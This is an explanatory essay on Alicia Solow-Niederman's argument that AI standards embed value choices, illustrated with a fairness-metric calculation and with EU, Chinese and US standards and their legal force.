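# Alicia Solow-Niederman's "Can AI Standards Have Politics?"

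## The essay and its argument that no standard is neutral

In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (2023), a 16-page essay, Alicia Solow-Niederman argues that AI standards are neither objective nor neutral, because the people who write them make choices about values. A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way to make, test, describe or manage something. Solow-Niederman is an associate professor at George Washington University Law School who works on privacy, administrative law and the governance of artificial intelligence. Her CV lists the essay as an invited workshop contribution, and she presented it at a UCLA webinar on AI standards in May 2023. It was published in UCLA Law Review's *Discourse*, which carries shorter articles for lawyers and non-lawyers. According to her author's note, she settled the text in April 2023, and the paper was posted on SSRN, a repository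 for research papers, in February 2024. This account of the argument is based on the essay's abstract, which gives only an outline, and not on the full text.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?*, published on 5 April 2023, describes the European Union nearing completion of its AI Act, the British government issuing a white paper on AI regulation, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishing the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework, which gives voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. All of these texts used words such as "fair", "robust" and "transparent". Somebody still had to work out what a company must do to satisfy them, and standards were the obvious place to specify it.

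### What a standard is

The official definition comes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. As Electropedia's *standard* (2013) reproduces it, a standard is a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, in order to achieve "the optimum degree of order" in a given context. A note adds that standards should draw on the results of science, technology and experience. Calling the order "optimum" assumes that a best arrangement exists and that the people drafting the standard can find it.

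Standards bodies, such as ISO and, at the European level, CEN and CENELEC, write and publish standards. Most are private non-profits whose members come mainly from industry, though NIST is a government agency. Standards bodies also reach agreement in different ways. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) contrast ISO, which has formal votes and rules on balanced representation, with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which requires only "rough consensus". From around the 1980s, small consortia of private firms offered a faster process by skipping most of the deliberation with other interested parties.

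Standards differ from statutes and agency rules in where their authority comes from. NAIAC (2023), the federal government's advisory committee on AI, explains that in the United States, Congress passes statutes and executive agencies issue regulations under power delegated by Congress. A standards body ordinarily has no such power. Companies follow its standards because customers expect it, or because their products have to work with other companies' products. Some standards are binding law, such as the US federal standard for children's car seats, but the essay's title refers to the voluntary kind.

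Lawyers class voluntary standards as soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct but are not directly enforceable as law. Soft law also includes codes of conduct, certification schemes and statements of principle. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites one survey that identified more than 600 AI soft law programmes and another that collected more than 1,400 AI standards from four organisations. Many of them overlap or compete. This is a problem for voluntary instruments because, as Abdu and Jacobs point out, standards risk losing their effect when there are too many and no agreement on which to adopt.

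### The argument, step by step

Solow-Niederman begins by explaining why standards appeal to regulators. Without them, a legislature that wants AI systems to be fair would have to define fairness and defend its definition. Standards seem to offer "plug-and-play guardrails" that establish the best way of doing something and that anyone can reuse anywhere, without the burden of formal legal intervention. ISO describes its own standards in almost the same words. She adds that the appeal is stronger where people disagree about values, because a neutral procedure would seem to let everyone proceed without first resolving the disagreement.

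Some people do hold this view. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, attributes the agency's century of success to its ability to keep politics away from science and remain neutral. Other supporters are more guarded. Mueller and Yoo (2025) call standards a "vital opportunity" for AI governance, but not a cure-all. They acknowledge that standards involve tradeoffs, which they think good institutional design and government support can manage.

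Solow-Niederman replies that standards "do not appear out of thin air". People construct them inside particular institutions, under political and economic incentives and constraints, and she gives one example each from the European Union, China and the United States. There are also examples outside AI. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful companies may push for complicated standards to make life harder for new competitors. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, richer countries led the work on international food safety standards because they could afford to take part, and poorer countries that export food now find the added cost harder to bear.

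From there she concludes that standards are neither objective nor neutral, meaning that they contain value choices (her term is "normative choices"). These are decisions between competing goals or interests that facts alone cannot settle. Human authorship is not enough to establish this conclusion. People also compiled the table of boiling points in a chemistry handbook, probably under budget and career pressures, but that doesn't make the table political. If those pressures had produced a wrong figure, a careful chemist could correct it, whereas a value choice has no right figure to restore. Her argument therefore depends on showing that the people who write AI standards face value choices.

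The claim that no standard is neutral is often doubtful for older standards. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), an article on private oversight of AI, traces standards bodies back to engineers who needed to agree on screw threads, telegraph coils and the chemistry of steel rails. Where the public interest was involved, as in preventing boiler explosions on riverboats, nobody contested it. The AI standards that governments now leave to the same kind of organisation include "core human values". This contrast supports a narrower claim than Solow-Niederman's, since her sentence "Standards have politics" has no qualifier. Her broader claim can be defended in a weak form, because even the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD had commercial winners and losers, although governments had little reason to get involved. But the argument is much stronger where a standard affects how people are treated.

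AI standards seem to raise questions of value quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute found many ambiguities in the European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC. The Commission asked for "representative" datasets, for instance, but it is unclear whether representativeness is a mathematical, legal or moral question. Robustness raises a similar difficulty, because somebody has to decide how much testing is enough and which situations to test first.

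Solow-Niederman's last step is a tentative claim about consequences. Recognising the value choices in standards "may undermine the functional utility of standards" as soft law, because they were useful for offering a "single, best formula" to spread across contexts. A regulator who learns that the formula reflects another institution's priorities has less reason to take it on trust. Sharma (2024) is more optimistic in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, a paper on AI systems that claim to do impossible things. Sharma cites the essay for the point that standards are political artifacts and infers that outsiders can influence them, so campaigners with technical expertise should take their case to NIST.

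### What "politics" means here

The title echoes a famous paper by the political theorist Langdon Winner, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner argued that people can judge machines and structures for their political qualities as well as their efficiency, and he distinguished two ways a technology can be political.

In one sense, a technology is political because its design or arrangement settles an issue between groups of people. Winner's best-known example is a set of road bridges on Long Island. In Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses built them too low for buses, which kept poorer and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed the story, but the general point does not depend on anyone intending harm. Winner also discusses a mechanical tomato harvester that favoured large growers over small ones, without supposing that anybody had planned it.

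In the other sense, a technology is political because it requires, or strongly favours, a particular form of social organisation. The standard example is the atomic bomb, which requires a tight chain of command whoever owns it. Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, call such technologies "inherently political artifacts". They argue that the idea deserves more attention for AI in government, because AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure encourages partnerships with private companies.

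Solow-Niederman claims that AI standards are political in a sense similar to the Long Island bridges. A standard reflects the choices of the people who write it, and other writers in another institution could have chosen differently. Comparing three jurisdictions is a sensible way to show this. She does not make the more ambitious, abstract argument that AI standards can only work under a particular political order. One could try to argue this, since most people with the expertise to write standards already work in industry, so perhaps the whole method favours industry whatever any given document contains. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) puts Winner's meaning of "politics" neatly: artifacts are the product of politics and also produce it, which doesn't imply that a document has opinions.

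### One tool and two standards

A small hypothetical calculation illustrates how a technical document can contain a value choice. A benefits office uses an AI tool to flag claims for investigation. A claim merits investigation if it contains a serious error. The claimants fall into two groups of 1,000, and serious errors are twice as common in the first group as in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
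|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly qualify | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged by the tool | 500 | 250 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Share of qualifying claims found | 75% | 75% |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-qualifying claims wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 33% | 12.5% |

Suppose a standards body wants to require that such tools treat groups equally. The tool passes if the standard requires equal precision, since its precision is 60% for both groups. It fails if the standard requires equal false positive rates, because 200 of the 600 blameless claimants in the first group face an investigation, compared with 100 of the 800 in the second.

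Each requirement has a decent argument behind it. With equal precision, a flag is as likely to be correct in one group as in the other, so an investigator has no reason to take flags on one group more seriously. Equal false positive rates protect people who have done nothing wrong from facing a higher risk of investigation in one group than in the other. Here, a blameless claimant's risk is one in three in the first group and one in eight in the second, and equal precision does little to help the claimant in the first group.

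The obvious response is to build a tool that meets both requirements, but the arithmetic stands in the way. Write *p* for the share of a group that truly qualifies, *h* for the share of those that the tool finds, and *q* for its precision. For every right flag there are (1 − *q*)/*q* wrong ones, which gives

false positive rate = *h* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *h* at 75% and *q* at 60%, the first two terms multiply to one half. The false positive rate is then half of 400/600 in the first group and half of 200/800 in the second, giving the 33% and 12.5% in the table. As long as the groups differ in *p*, a tool that finds some qualifying claims and makes some mistakes cannot equalise all three measures, so somebody has to decide which inequality to accept. The office could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 12.5% by allowing only 75 wrong flags there. But at 60%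 precision, 75 wrong flags go with only about 112 right ones, so the tool would find roughly 28% of the serious errors in the first group while still finding 75% in the second.

Better measurement would make every figure in the table more accurate, but it would not determine which row ought to be equal. Another candidate is the share of each group that an employer selects, which is the only measure used in the US four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for detecting employment discrimination. The rule treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign. The tool also fails a similar test, since it flags 50% of one group and 25% of the other.

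A standards body can avoid choosing a single metric for bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that a standard might list several metrics instead of fixing one and a pass mark, and mentions a CEN-CENELEC project that planned to offer only "example metrics". That may well be wise where applications differ, but somebody still has to pick from the list, and it will often be the company selling the product. A company whose tool performed like the one above would presumably pick precision.

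## Value choices in EU, Chinese and US standards for AI

People who write AI standards face other contested decisions besides choosing a fairness metric. The abstract of *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* does not name the European, Chinese and American examples that Solow-Niederman analyses, so the ones below may not be hers. Some date from after she finished writing.

### European Union: how much risk is acceptable

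The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places detailed obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as tools for hiring or policing. It follows the model of European product safety law. As *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains, legislation under this model sets "essential requirements" and leaves manufacturers some flexibility in how to meet them. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request, fill in the details of an EU law. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around a soft belly of technical standards.

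Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC drafts the EU's AI standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process. The Commission's request lists the legal provisions that the standards should support and sets target dates. National delegations prepare drafts in working groups. An annex then maps each requirement in the draft to a provision of the AI Act, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. Finally, the national standards bodies comment and vote. Large multinational companies are over-represented in the European standards organisations, so the drafters often work for firms that will have to comply.

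Some of these decisions come down to the choice of a verb. In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. For example, a draft clause might say that providers "shall" test a system separately on each ethnic group. If a working group changed the verb to "should", a company could skip the test and still conform to the standard. This seemingly editorial change would decide whether minorities can count on the system having been tested on their group.

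The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk, which is what remains after the provider has taken precautions, is acceptable. Engineers have long done this for machinery, often by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. The method is harder to apply to rights. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example is choosing between two tools. One wrongly delays the payments of 300 people by a week each, and the other wrongly stops the payments of 30 people for ten weeks each. With either tool, claimants go without payments for 300 weeks in total, so the formula scores them equally. A claimant who could get through one week without money but not ten would not consider them equal, and a human rights lawyer might object to adding up the weeks at all. The committee can standardise how companies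 estimate such harms, but no estimate will show which tool is acceptable.

Bisconti and Galisai strongly support standards but acknowledge the difficulty. They argue that a general AI standard cannot set error thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be intolerable in medical diagnosis. How much error is tolerable depends partly on what they call "societal expectations". They propose that general standards specify testing methods and the evidence a company must keep, while a separate profile for each sector sets the thresholds. A profile for hospital triage could set the minimum share of sick patients the tool must catch and of healthy patients it must correctly clear.

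This is sensible engineering, and it would give the decision to people who know the sector, but they would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each missed patient avoided. The triage example also contains a less obvious choice. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that the tool's confidence estimates should stay calibrated across demographic groups, so that a stated 70% risk means 70% in each group. Calibration is closely related to equal precision, and it too generally leads to unequal error rates when an illness is more common in one group than in another. A hospital might well prefer calibration, but a patient in the group with more false alarms could reasonably disagree.

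Bias is also difficult to standardise because, as Bisconti and Galisai note, it depends on context and needs testing in realistic scenarios, which a single score cannot replace. Someone has to choose those scenarios. On data, Bisconti and Galisai point out that companies often train on data other people collected, so a standard requiring full control over every dataset would block legitimate products, while one with no rules on data would fail to make systems trustworthy. They recommend stricter control where the stakes are higher, which seems right, though someone again has to rank the stakes.

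The Act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems raises a problem of expertise. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* contrasts a technical community, which focuses on testing and measuring risk before deployment, with a legal community, which focuses on who is responsible, what process people are owed and how they can challenge a decision. Few people know both fields well. An engineer might regard a screen and an override button as adequate oversight, whereas a lawyer would want to know whether the employee using them has the time to investigate and the authority to disagree. The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose research included interviews with people developing the standards, concluded that EU standardisation policy and the AI Act together create a regulatory gap. It also examined how civil society organisations could help to close that gap.

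The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when Solow-Niederman finished the essay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028. The amendment gave companies 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, to meet the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems. It did not change the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

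Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the official citation of EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI. Official citation gives a European standard its legal effect. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, including its procedures, responsibilities and records, and is probably the easiest subject to agree on. A company can keep thorough records of how it chose a fairness metric without helping the claimants who lose out under that metric.

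### China: categories for people and for speech

Chinese standards offer a blunter example. IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, examined standards for public security cameras, and Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* summarises its findings. One standard, GA/T 1400.3-2017, contains a code for recording a person's ethnicity, including skin colour. IPVM identified the camera manufacturers Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision as co-authors, though Dahua denies involvement. The face recognition standard GA/T 1756-2020 sorts skin colour into "white, black, yellow, brown, other". IPVM named the facial recognition company Yitu as a co-author of that standard, which passed in November 2020 and was due to take effect in May 2021. Beijing, Shanghai and several provinces adopted the surveillance standards.

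A code like this is technically modest. If every manufacturer records the same attributes in the same format, the police can combine footage from different makes of camera. Standards bodies have solved similar compatibility problems, such as matching screw threads, for more than a century. A defender could add that police forces in many countries record a suspect's apparent ethnicity when a witness describes it.

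However, a witness describes one suspect after a crime, whereas a camera can classify everybody who walks past. Whether it should do so is contested, and a shared code makes this the default for every manufacturer and city that adopts the standard. Charles Rollet, who wrote the IPVM report, said it was the first time IPVM had seen public camera networks "tracking people by these sensitive categories explicitly at this scale". Critics fear particularly for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese state already treats harshly. The existence of a code does not prove that a particular camera network uses it against anyone, but it makes such use easier because the equipment arrives with the category built in. Dividing human skin into four colours and an "other" is also a choice that no improvement in camera technology could prove correct.

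The companies' role suggests that the state did not simply impose the standard. Manufacturers that help write a specification can make sure their own products meet it, and they have a commercial reason to want more features in it. Government priorities and business incentives may have aligned here, which would fit Solow-Niederman's claim that both political and economic pressures shape standards.

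Legislators can settle some value choices themselves instead of leaving them to standards bodies. As Sharma recounts, the EU's final AI Act bans the use of biometric information to predict a person's race, religious beliefs, political opinions or sexual orientation, with fairly open exemptions for law enforcement. Outside those exemptions, no technical committee has to decide how many racial categories such a system should have, because elected politicians have banned it.

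These two standards do not represent all Chinese standards. Encode AI quotes Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, as saying that "only a tiny share" of technical standards developed in China reflects authoritarian values. He worries that if those few become international standards, engineers elsewhere will build on them and take them for granted. His estimate suggests that a country's political system does not shape all its standards equally.

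China has since applied the same method to speech. Its national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, developed from an earlier technical document, TC260-003. Together they turn the government's rules on political content into banks of test questions and required pass rates. In such a test, a developer puts the questions to the model, marks each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and calculates the share that pass. Two laboratories using the same questions and marking guide should get similar results. The test could therefore provide the reproducible checks that Bisconti and Galisai demand of European standards.

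Reproducibility would not make the test neutral, because somebody still has to decide which political questions to include and which answers fail, and statistics cannot help with either decision. The pass rate also involves a trade-off, since a stricter one gives developers more reason to build models that refuse harmless questions about history or government in case an answer strays too close to a forbidden subject. A standard can be rigorous and still be political in what it measures, so the precision of a Western standard does not show that it is neutral either.

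### United States: leaving the choice to the user

The best-known American document, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), has a much softer tone. Congress directed NIST to write it, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after a consultation that included a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, 2023).

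The framework divides risk management into four functions:

- **Govern** covers the policies, responsibilities and culture of the whole organisation, and applies at every stage.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect.
- **Measure** means testing and tracking the risks.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first and acting on them.

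A benefits office following these steps would make someone responsible for its fraud tool, identify the claimants it might harm, measure how often it wrongly flags them, and decide what to do about the results.

NIST also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system. It should be valid (it does what it is meant to do), reliable, safe, secure against attack and resilient when something fails. It should also be transparent, accountable and fair, with harmful bias kept under control, and it should protect privacy and produce explainable and interpretable results. These characteristics can conflict, even though few people would object to any of them. To check whether its tool treats ethnic groups fairly, the office needs to know claimants' ethnicity, and collecting that information reduces their privacy. The framework leaves each organisation to settle such trade-offs and decide how much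 risk to tolerate.

This restraint is reasonable. NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size in every sector, so it faced the same obstacle as the European committee did with its general standards. A single limit on acceptable error would be too strict for a video game or dangerously lax for a hospital. NIST also has no authority to impose such a limit.

But leaving the decision to the organisation is a choice about who decides. A wrong flag might take up an hour of a benefits investigator's time and leave the claimant short of a month's rent. If the benefits office sets the tolerance, it also decides how much the claimant's loss counts. NIST could have recommended minimum protections for people in the claimant's position, or suggested that they have a say in setting the tolerance. Either would also have been a value choice, in favour of a different group. Some critics think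 the framework is too open-ended to count as a standard.

Sharma writes about what he calls "Impossible AI", such as software that can supposedly read criminality from a face. He found that NIST's AI RMF never mentions LGBTQ+ people or the detection of gender or sexuality. A separate NIST report on bias describes inferences about sexual orientation as "not scientifically supported", but he thinks it stops well short of a compelling judgement that nobody should make them. He also reports that NIST defended some work on software that infers emotions as "emerging experimental" and attributed errors to "spurious correlations".

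Omitting a particular product from a framework is weaker evidence of a value choice than including an ethnicity code, because a short general framework has to omit most applications. Sharma's examples are also contested. He concedes that many researchers think better technology will overcome the obstacle to emotion recognition. His stronger point is that discussing whether a gender classifier is equally accurate for Black and white faces already assumes that a classifier can read gender from a face. He says the NIST bias report's discussion of gender identification deals largely with racial bias and ignores whether the task is valid.

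Sharma advises campaigners to take their case to NIST, partly because standards are political, as Solow-Niederman argues. He also considers the agency a promising target because it is small, fairly new to AI and dependent on outside expertise. Because NIST is a technical organisation, he expects it to be receptive to technical arguments about whether a system can work, even amid the wider politics of AI. He recommends that campaigners press for guidance on when not to deploy a system at all.

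The White House can also influence NIST. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the year after Sharma wrote, it told NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has not yet published a revised version, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still describes version 1.0 as "being revised". NIST supplemented the framework with a profile on generative AI in July 2024, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure.

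The executive summary of version 1.0 warns of "inequitable" outcomes, lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and treats sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI. An editor at NIST will have to decide whether each of these falls under the instruction, so a search for three phrases won't be enough to complete the revision.

Supporters of the instruction can argue that these topics were ideological and did not belong in technical guidance. Opponents can reply that misinformation and discrimination are real risks and that deleting them is what's ideological. Both arguments imply that a list of risks reflects somebody's priorities. Neither depends on a measurement being wrong, as a correction to a table of boiling points would. Although the government presumably did not intend to support Solow-Niederman's thesis, the episode is therefore some of the clearest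 evidence for it.

NIST made a smaller change after an executive order of 29 September 2026, when it began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The same web page describes its information technology laboratory as a "neutral convener" of organisations with differing views, as "an active voice for industry", and as working to make the United States pre-eminent in standards and to combat its adversaries' influence. These descriptions may be compatible, since a convener can be even-handed between American companies while taking its own country's side abroad, but this is a very loose use of "neutral". The name "super intelligence" does not change what any test measures, though it could lead the public to think that the software has improved.

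### How openly each system states its values

Of the documents discussed here, the Chinese ones are the most explicit about their content. IPVM found the skin colour categories printed in the standard, and the purpose of a test for political content is hard to miss. Publishing a category tells people how a camera may classify them, but it does not give them a way to object.

The American framework lists its values in a document that is free to read, and NIST published the public comments on its drafts. The White House's instruction to delete certain topics was also public. The ranking of the values remains hidden, because each organisation makes its own trade-offs and need not disclose them. Later frameworks may not be as open. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the government had still not released its voluntary framework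 for testing the most advanced models, though it had finalised the framework in August.

The EU's commitment to fundamental rights appears in the AI Act itself, which legislators amended and voted on in public. Committees decide later how much risk to those rights is acceptable, in drafts that few outsiders see, and readers usually have to pay for the finished standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent.

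## How standards gain legal force and who answers for them

A company that dislikes the value choices in a voluntary standard can, in principle, ignore it, but doing so becomes riskier once the law attaches consequences to the standard. Under the AI Act, companies that follow certain standards are presumed to comply with the Act. Some US states offer a legal defence to companies that follow certain standards, and American juries may hear about standards in lawsuits.

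Solow-Niederman's premise in *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, that a standard can contain value choices, raises questions about legitimacy and accountability. Legitimacy is the quality that gives people reason to accept a rule, so the people a standard affects can ask who made its value choices and how. They can also ask whether the rule-makers are accountable, meaning that they must give reasons and face review, correction or removal. The paper's abstract does not mention legitimacy or accountability, and warns only that standards may become less useful as soft law.

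### From the Commission's request to the presumption

The European process starts when the Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC. The Commission sent its first AI request in 2023, before the AI Act passed, and replaced it in 2025. According to Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026), officials negotiate much of a request with the standards bodies before issuing it, and the bodies must then accept it.

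Joint Technical Committee 21, which has more than 1,000 experts, writes the drafts. National standards bodies comment during a public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote afterwards. Outside consultants usually check the finished text for the European Commission, but the Commission told a European Ombudsman inquiry that its own staff would assess the AI standards, using the consultants' checklist. If the staff are satisfied, the Commission adopts a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of conformity begins only with that citation.

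EN 18286, on quality management, has completed all these steps. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a company that sells a hiring tool, for example, to have a quality management system. If the company follows EN 18286, regulators must presume that it meets Article 17, as far as the standard covers that article. The company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the Act.

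The presumption does not cover whether the hiring tool is accurate or fair, because other articles deal with that. The risk management standard, which has to address how much risk is acceptable, was still a draft out for comment in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

Drafting committees can affect the law even before they finish their standards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems. In the recitals, the European Union gave "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. Legislators voted for the postponement, but delays in a private committee's work helped cause it.

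### Who can afford to take part

EU law recognises four organisations that represent others' interests in standard-setting, one each for small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. All four follow the work on AI standards. According to the European Commission, the small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group.

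Taking part in standard-setting costs money because the work goes on for years. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but these grants cover standards of every kind. Joint Technical Committee 21 alone had 40 AI standards published or in progress by November 2025. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but the organisations still named the cost and length of the process among their main difficulties.

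None of the four categories covers fundamental rights, a strange gap given that the law in question is meant to protect them. Equinet, 5Rights and Algorithm Audit take part anyway, and the Commission has funded some civil society participation through separate grants. But none of these groups can vote on the result. Since 2022, only national standards bodies have been able to decide on standards that the Commission requests.

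Access is worse at the international level. Hennessy and Mügge cite an EU advisory forum report which found that some ISO and IEC committees had refused to admit the environmental, trade union and small-business organisations. This matters in Europe too, because CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards or build on them. About 20 of the AI standards on the ISO and IEC committee's list overlap with the European work programme.

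A change of procedure in October 2025 weakened the public enquiry as well. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft can skip the formal vote if national bodies approve it at the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the enquiry will be held for the next version. A consumer group could therefore report a serious flaw during the enquiry, and companies could still gain a presumption of conformity by following the uncorrected text.

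It is hard to establish how far industry dominates the committee. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies are over-represented. The Commission replied that, according to an internal committee questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But a consultant whose clients are technology companies might count as independent, and outsiders cannot check because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

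### Reading and challenging a European standard

The Court of Justice has twice strengthened the public's position. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and accepted that it could interpret them. It also held that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and check the final text. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that the Commission had to disclose harmonised standards requested by two non-profit groups, because there was an overriding public interest in free access to the law.

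The European Commission accepts both rulings but reads the second narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so drafts, agendas and minutes can stay confidential. On that reading, the public's right to see EN 18286 began in October 2026, after the committee had made its choices. One seller's page still lists the published standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), as a paid download.

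The Commission's reasoning is legally coherent, since a draft gives nobody a presumption of conformity. But outsiders who want to influence a value choice need to know about it while the committee is still deciding. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested a working group's minutes and the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it did not hold them. Yet five officials in one unit of its AI Office have access to the committee's folders. The Commission can thus follow the drafting closely without holding records that the public could request under access-to-documents law.

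The European Parliament also has limited power over standards. After a standard is cited, Parliament or a member state can object that it does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it covers. The Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so Parliament has no binding veto. The grounds for objection are also narrow. If the Act requires "acceptable" risk and two error thresholds could both be called acceptable, Parliament cannot object simply because it prefers the stricter one.

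The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November and found no maladministration. The Ombudsman can criticise how the Commission supervises the process but cannot rewrite a standard.

### Whether Commission control makes standards more accountable

Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, studied how the Commission tries to steer work it has delegated. They examined more than fifty documents and interviewed ten people, including policymakers, standard setters and civil society representatives, between October 2024 and March 2025. The interviews were off the record and they chose interviewees largely by availability, so other researchers cannot check some of the claims. They acknowledge this and try to use documents to corroborate what interviewees told them.

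They identify eleven tactics, ranging from legal control to quiet persuasion. The EU changed the voting rules in 2022 after the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired too many votes, particularly in ETSI, the third European standards body. The Commission also gave ETSI only a secondary role in AI. Funding is another means of influence. Contributions to ETSI from the EU and its partner countries fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, but nobody has publicly explained the cut, so it is weak evidence of deliberate pressure.

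The Commission's most effective tactic is probably to refuse to cite a standard. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and judged it unsuitable for Article 17. Hennessy and Mügge explain that the standard deals with operational risk, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage operational risk well by protecting itself from lawsuits while doing little for the people its system is used to assess.

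Other kinds of influence are harder to trace. The Commission says it is involved in AI standards "much more than usual". Seven officials attend the committee's meetings as observers. They advise on the law but do not vote, and the Commission says they do not draft the standards. Standard setters told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the AI Act. The researchers consider this evidence too limited and classify the tactic as "not observed".

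They are similarly careful about the accelerated procedure of October 2025, which they call exceptional interference *if* pressure from the European Commission caused it. The Commission acknowledges that it urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays. That is consistent with pressure but does not show that the Commission asked them to skip a vote.

Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy-handed control could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation, which rests partly on its independence. That would be a real loss, but independence matters less when a committee decides how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Control is better judged by whether it leaves something that others can review. The Commission met this test when it refused ISO/IEC 42001, because it gave a reason based on a law that Parliament voted on. Even good advice fails the test if it is given in a closed meeting,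 because it moves the politics from the committee to the Commission and nobody outside can tell which of them made the choice.

### American states: a duty, a defence or a disclosure

US states have used the same documents without building anything like the European procedure. *Incentives or Obligations?*, an undated article by Fryc for the Future of Privacy Forum, compares their laws.

As first passed, Colorado's AI Act required deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to run a risk management programme aligned with NIST's AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Companies that complied gained an affirmative defence, which they would have to prove, against action by the state's attorney general. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards, so the original Act is more useful for understanding other states' bills than for predicting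 Colorado's law.

Texas enacted a law in 2025 that includes the defence but not the duty. A developer or deployer can invoke the defence by complying with the AI RMF or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. California asks for less, requiring developers of the most advanced models to disclose whether, and how far, they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. New York's RAISE Act is similar. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and that New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

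Some bills go further. Fryc describes proposals in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont for a safe harbour that would shield companies from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test its system according to industry best practice and send the attorney general information about its training data, foreseeable risks and test results. A Washington bill would presume that companies following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 comply with the statute, much as the EU does with harmonised standards.

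The AI RMF is an awkward basis for a defence because it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Suppose the company selling the benefits office's fraud tool sets a high tolerance for wrong flags, records its reasons and tests the tool against that figure. The company could argue that it followed the framework. A court might want more, but the claimant would have trouble identifying a provision the company had violated. The law would then protect a value choice that the company had made alone.

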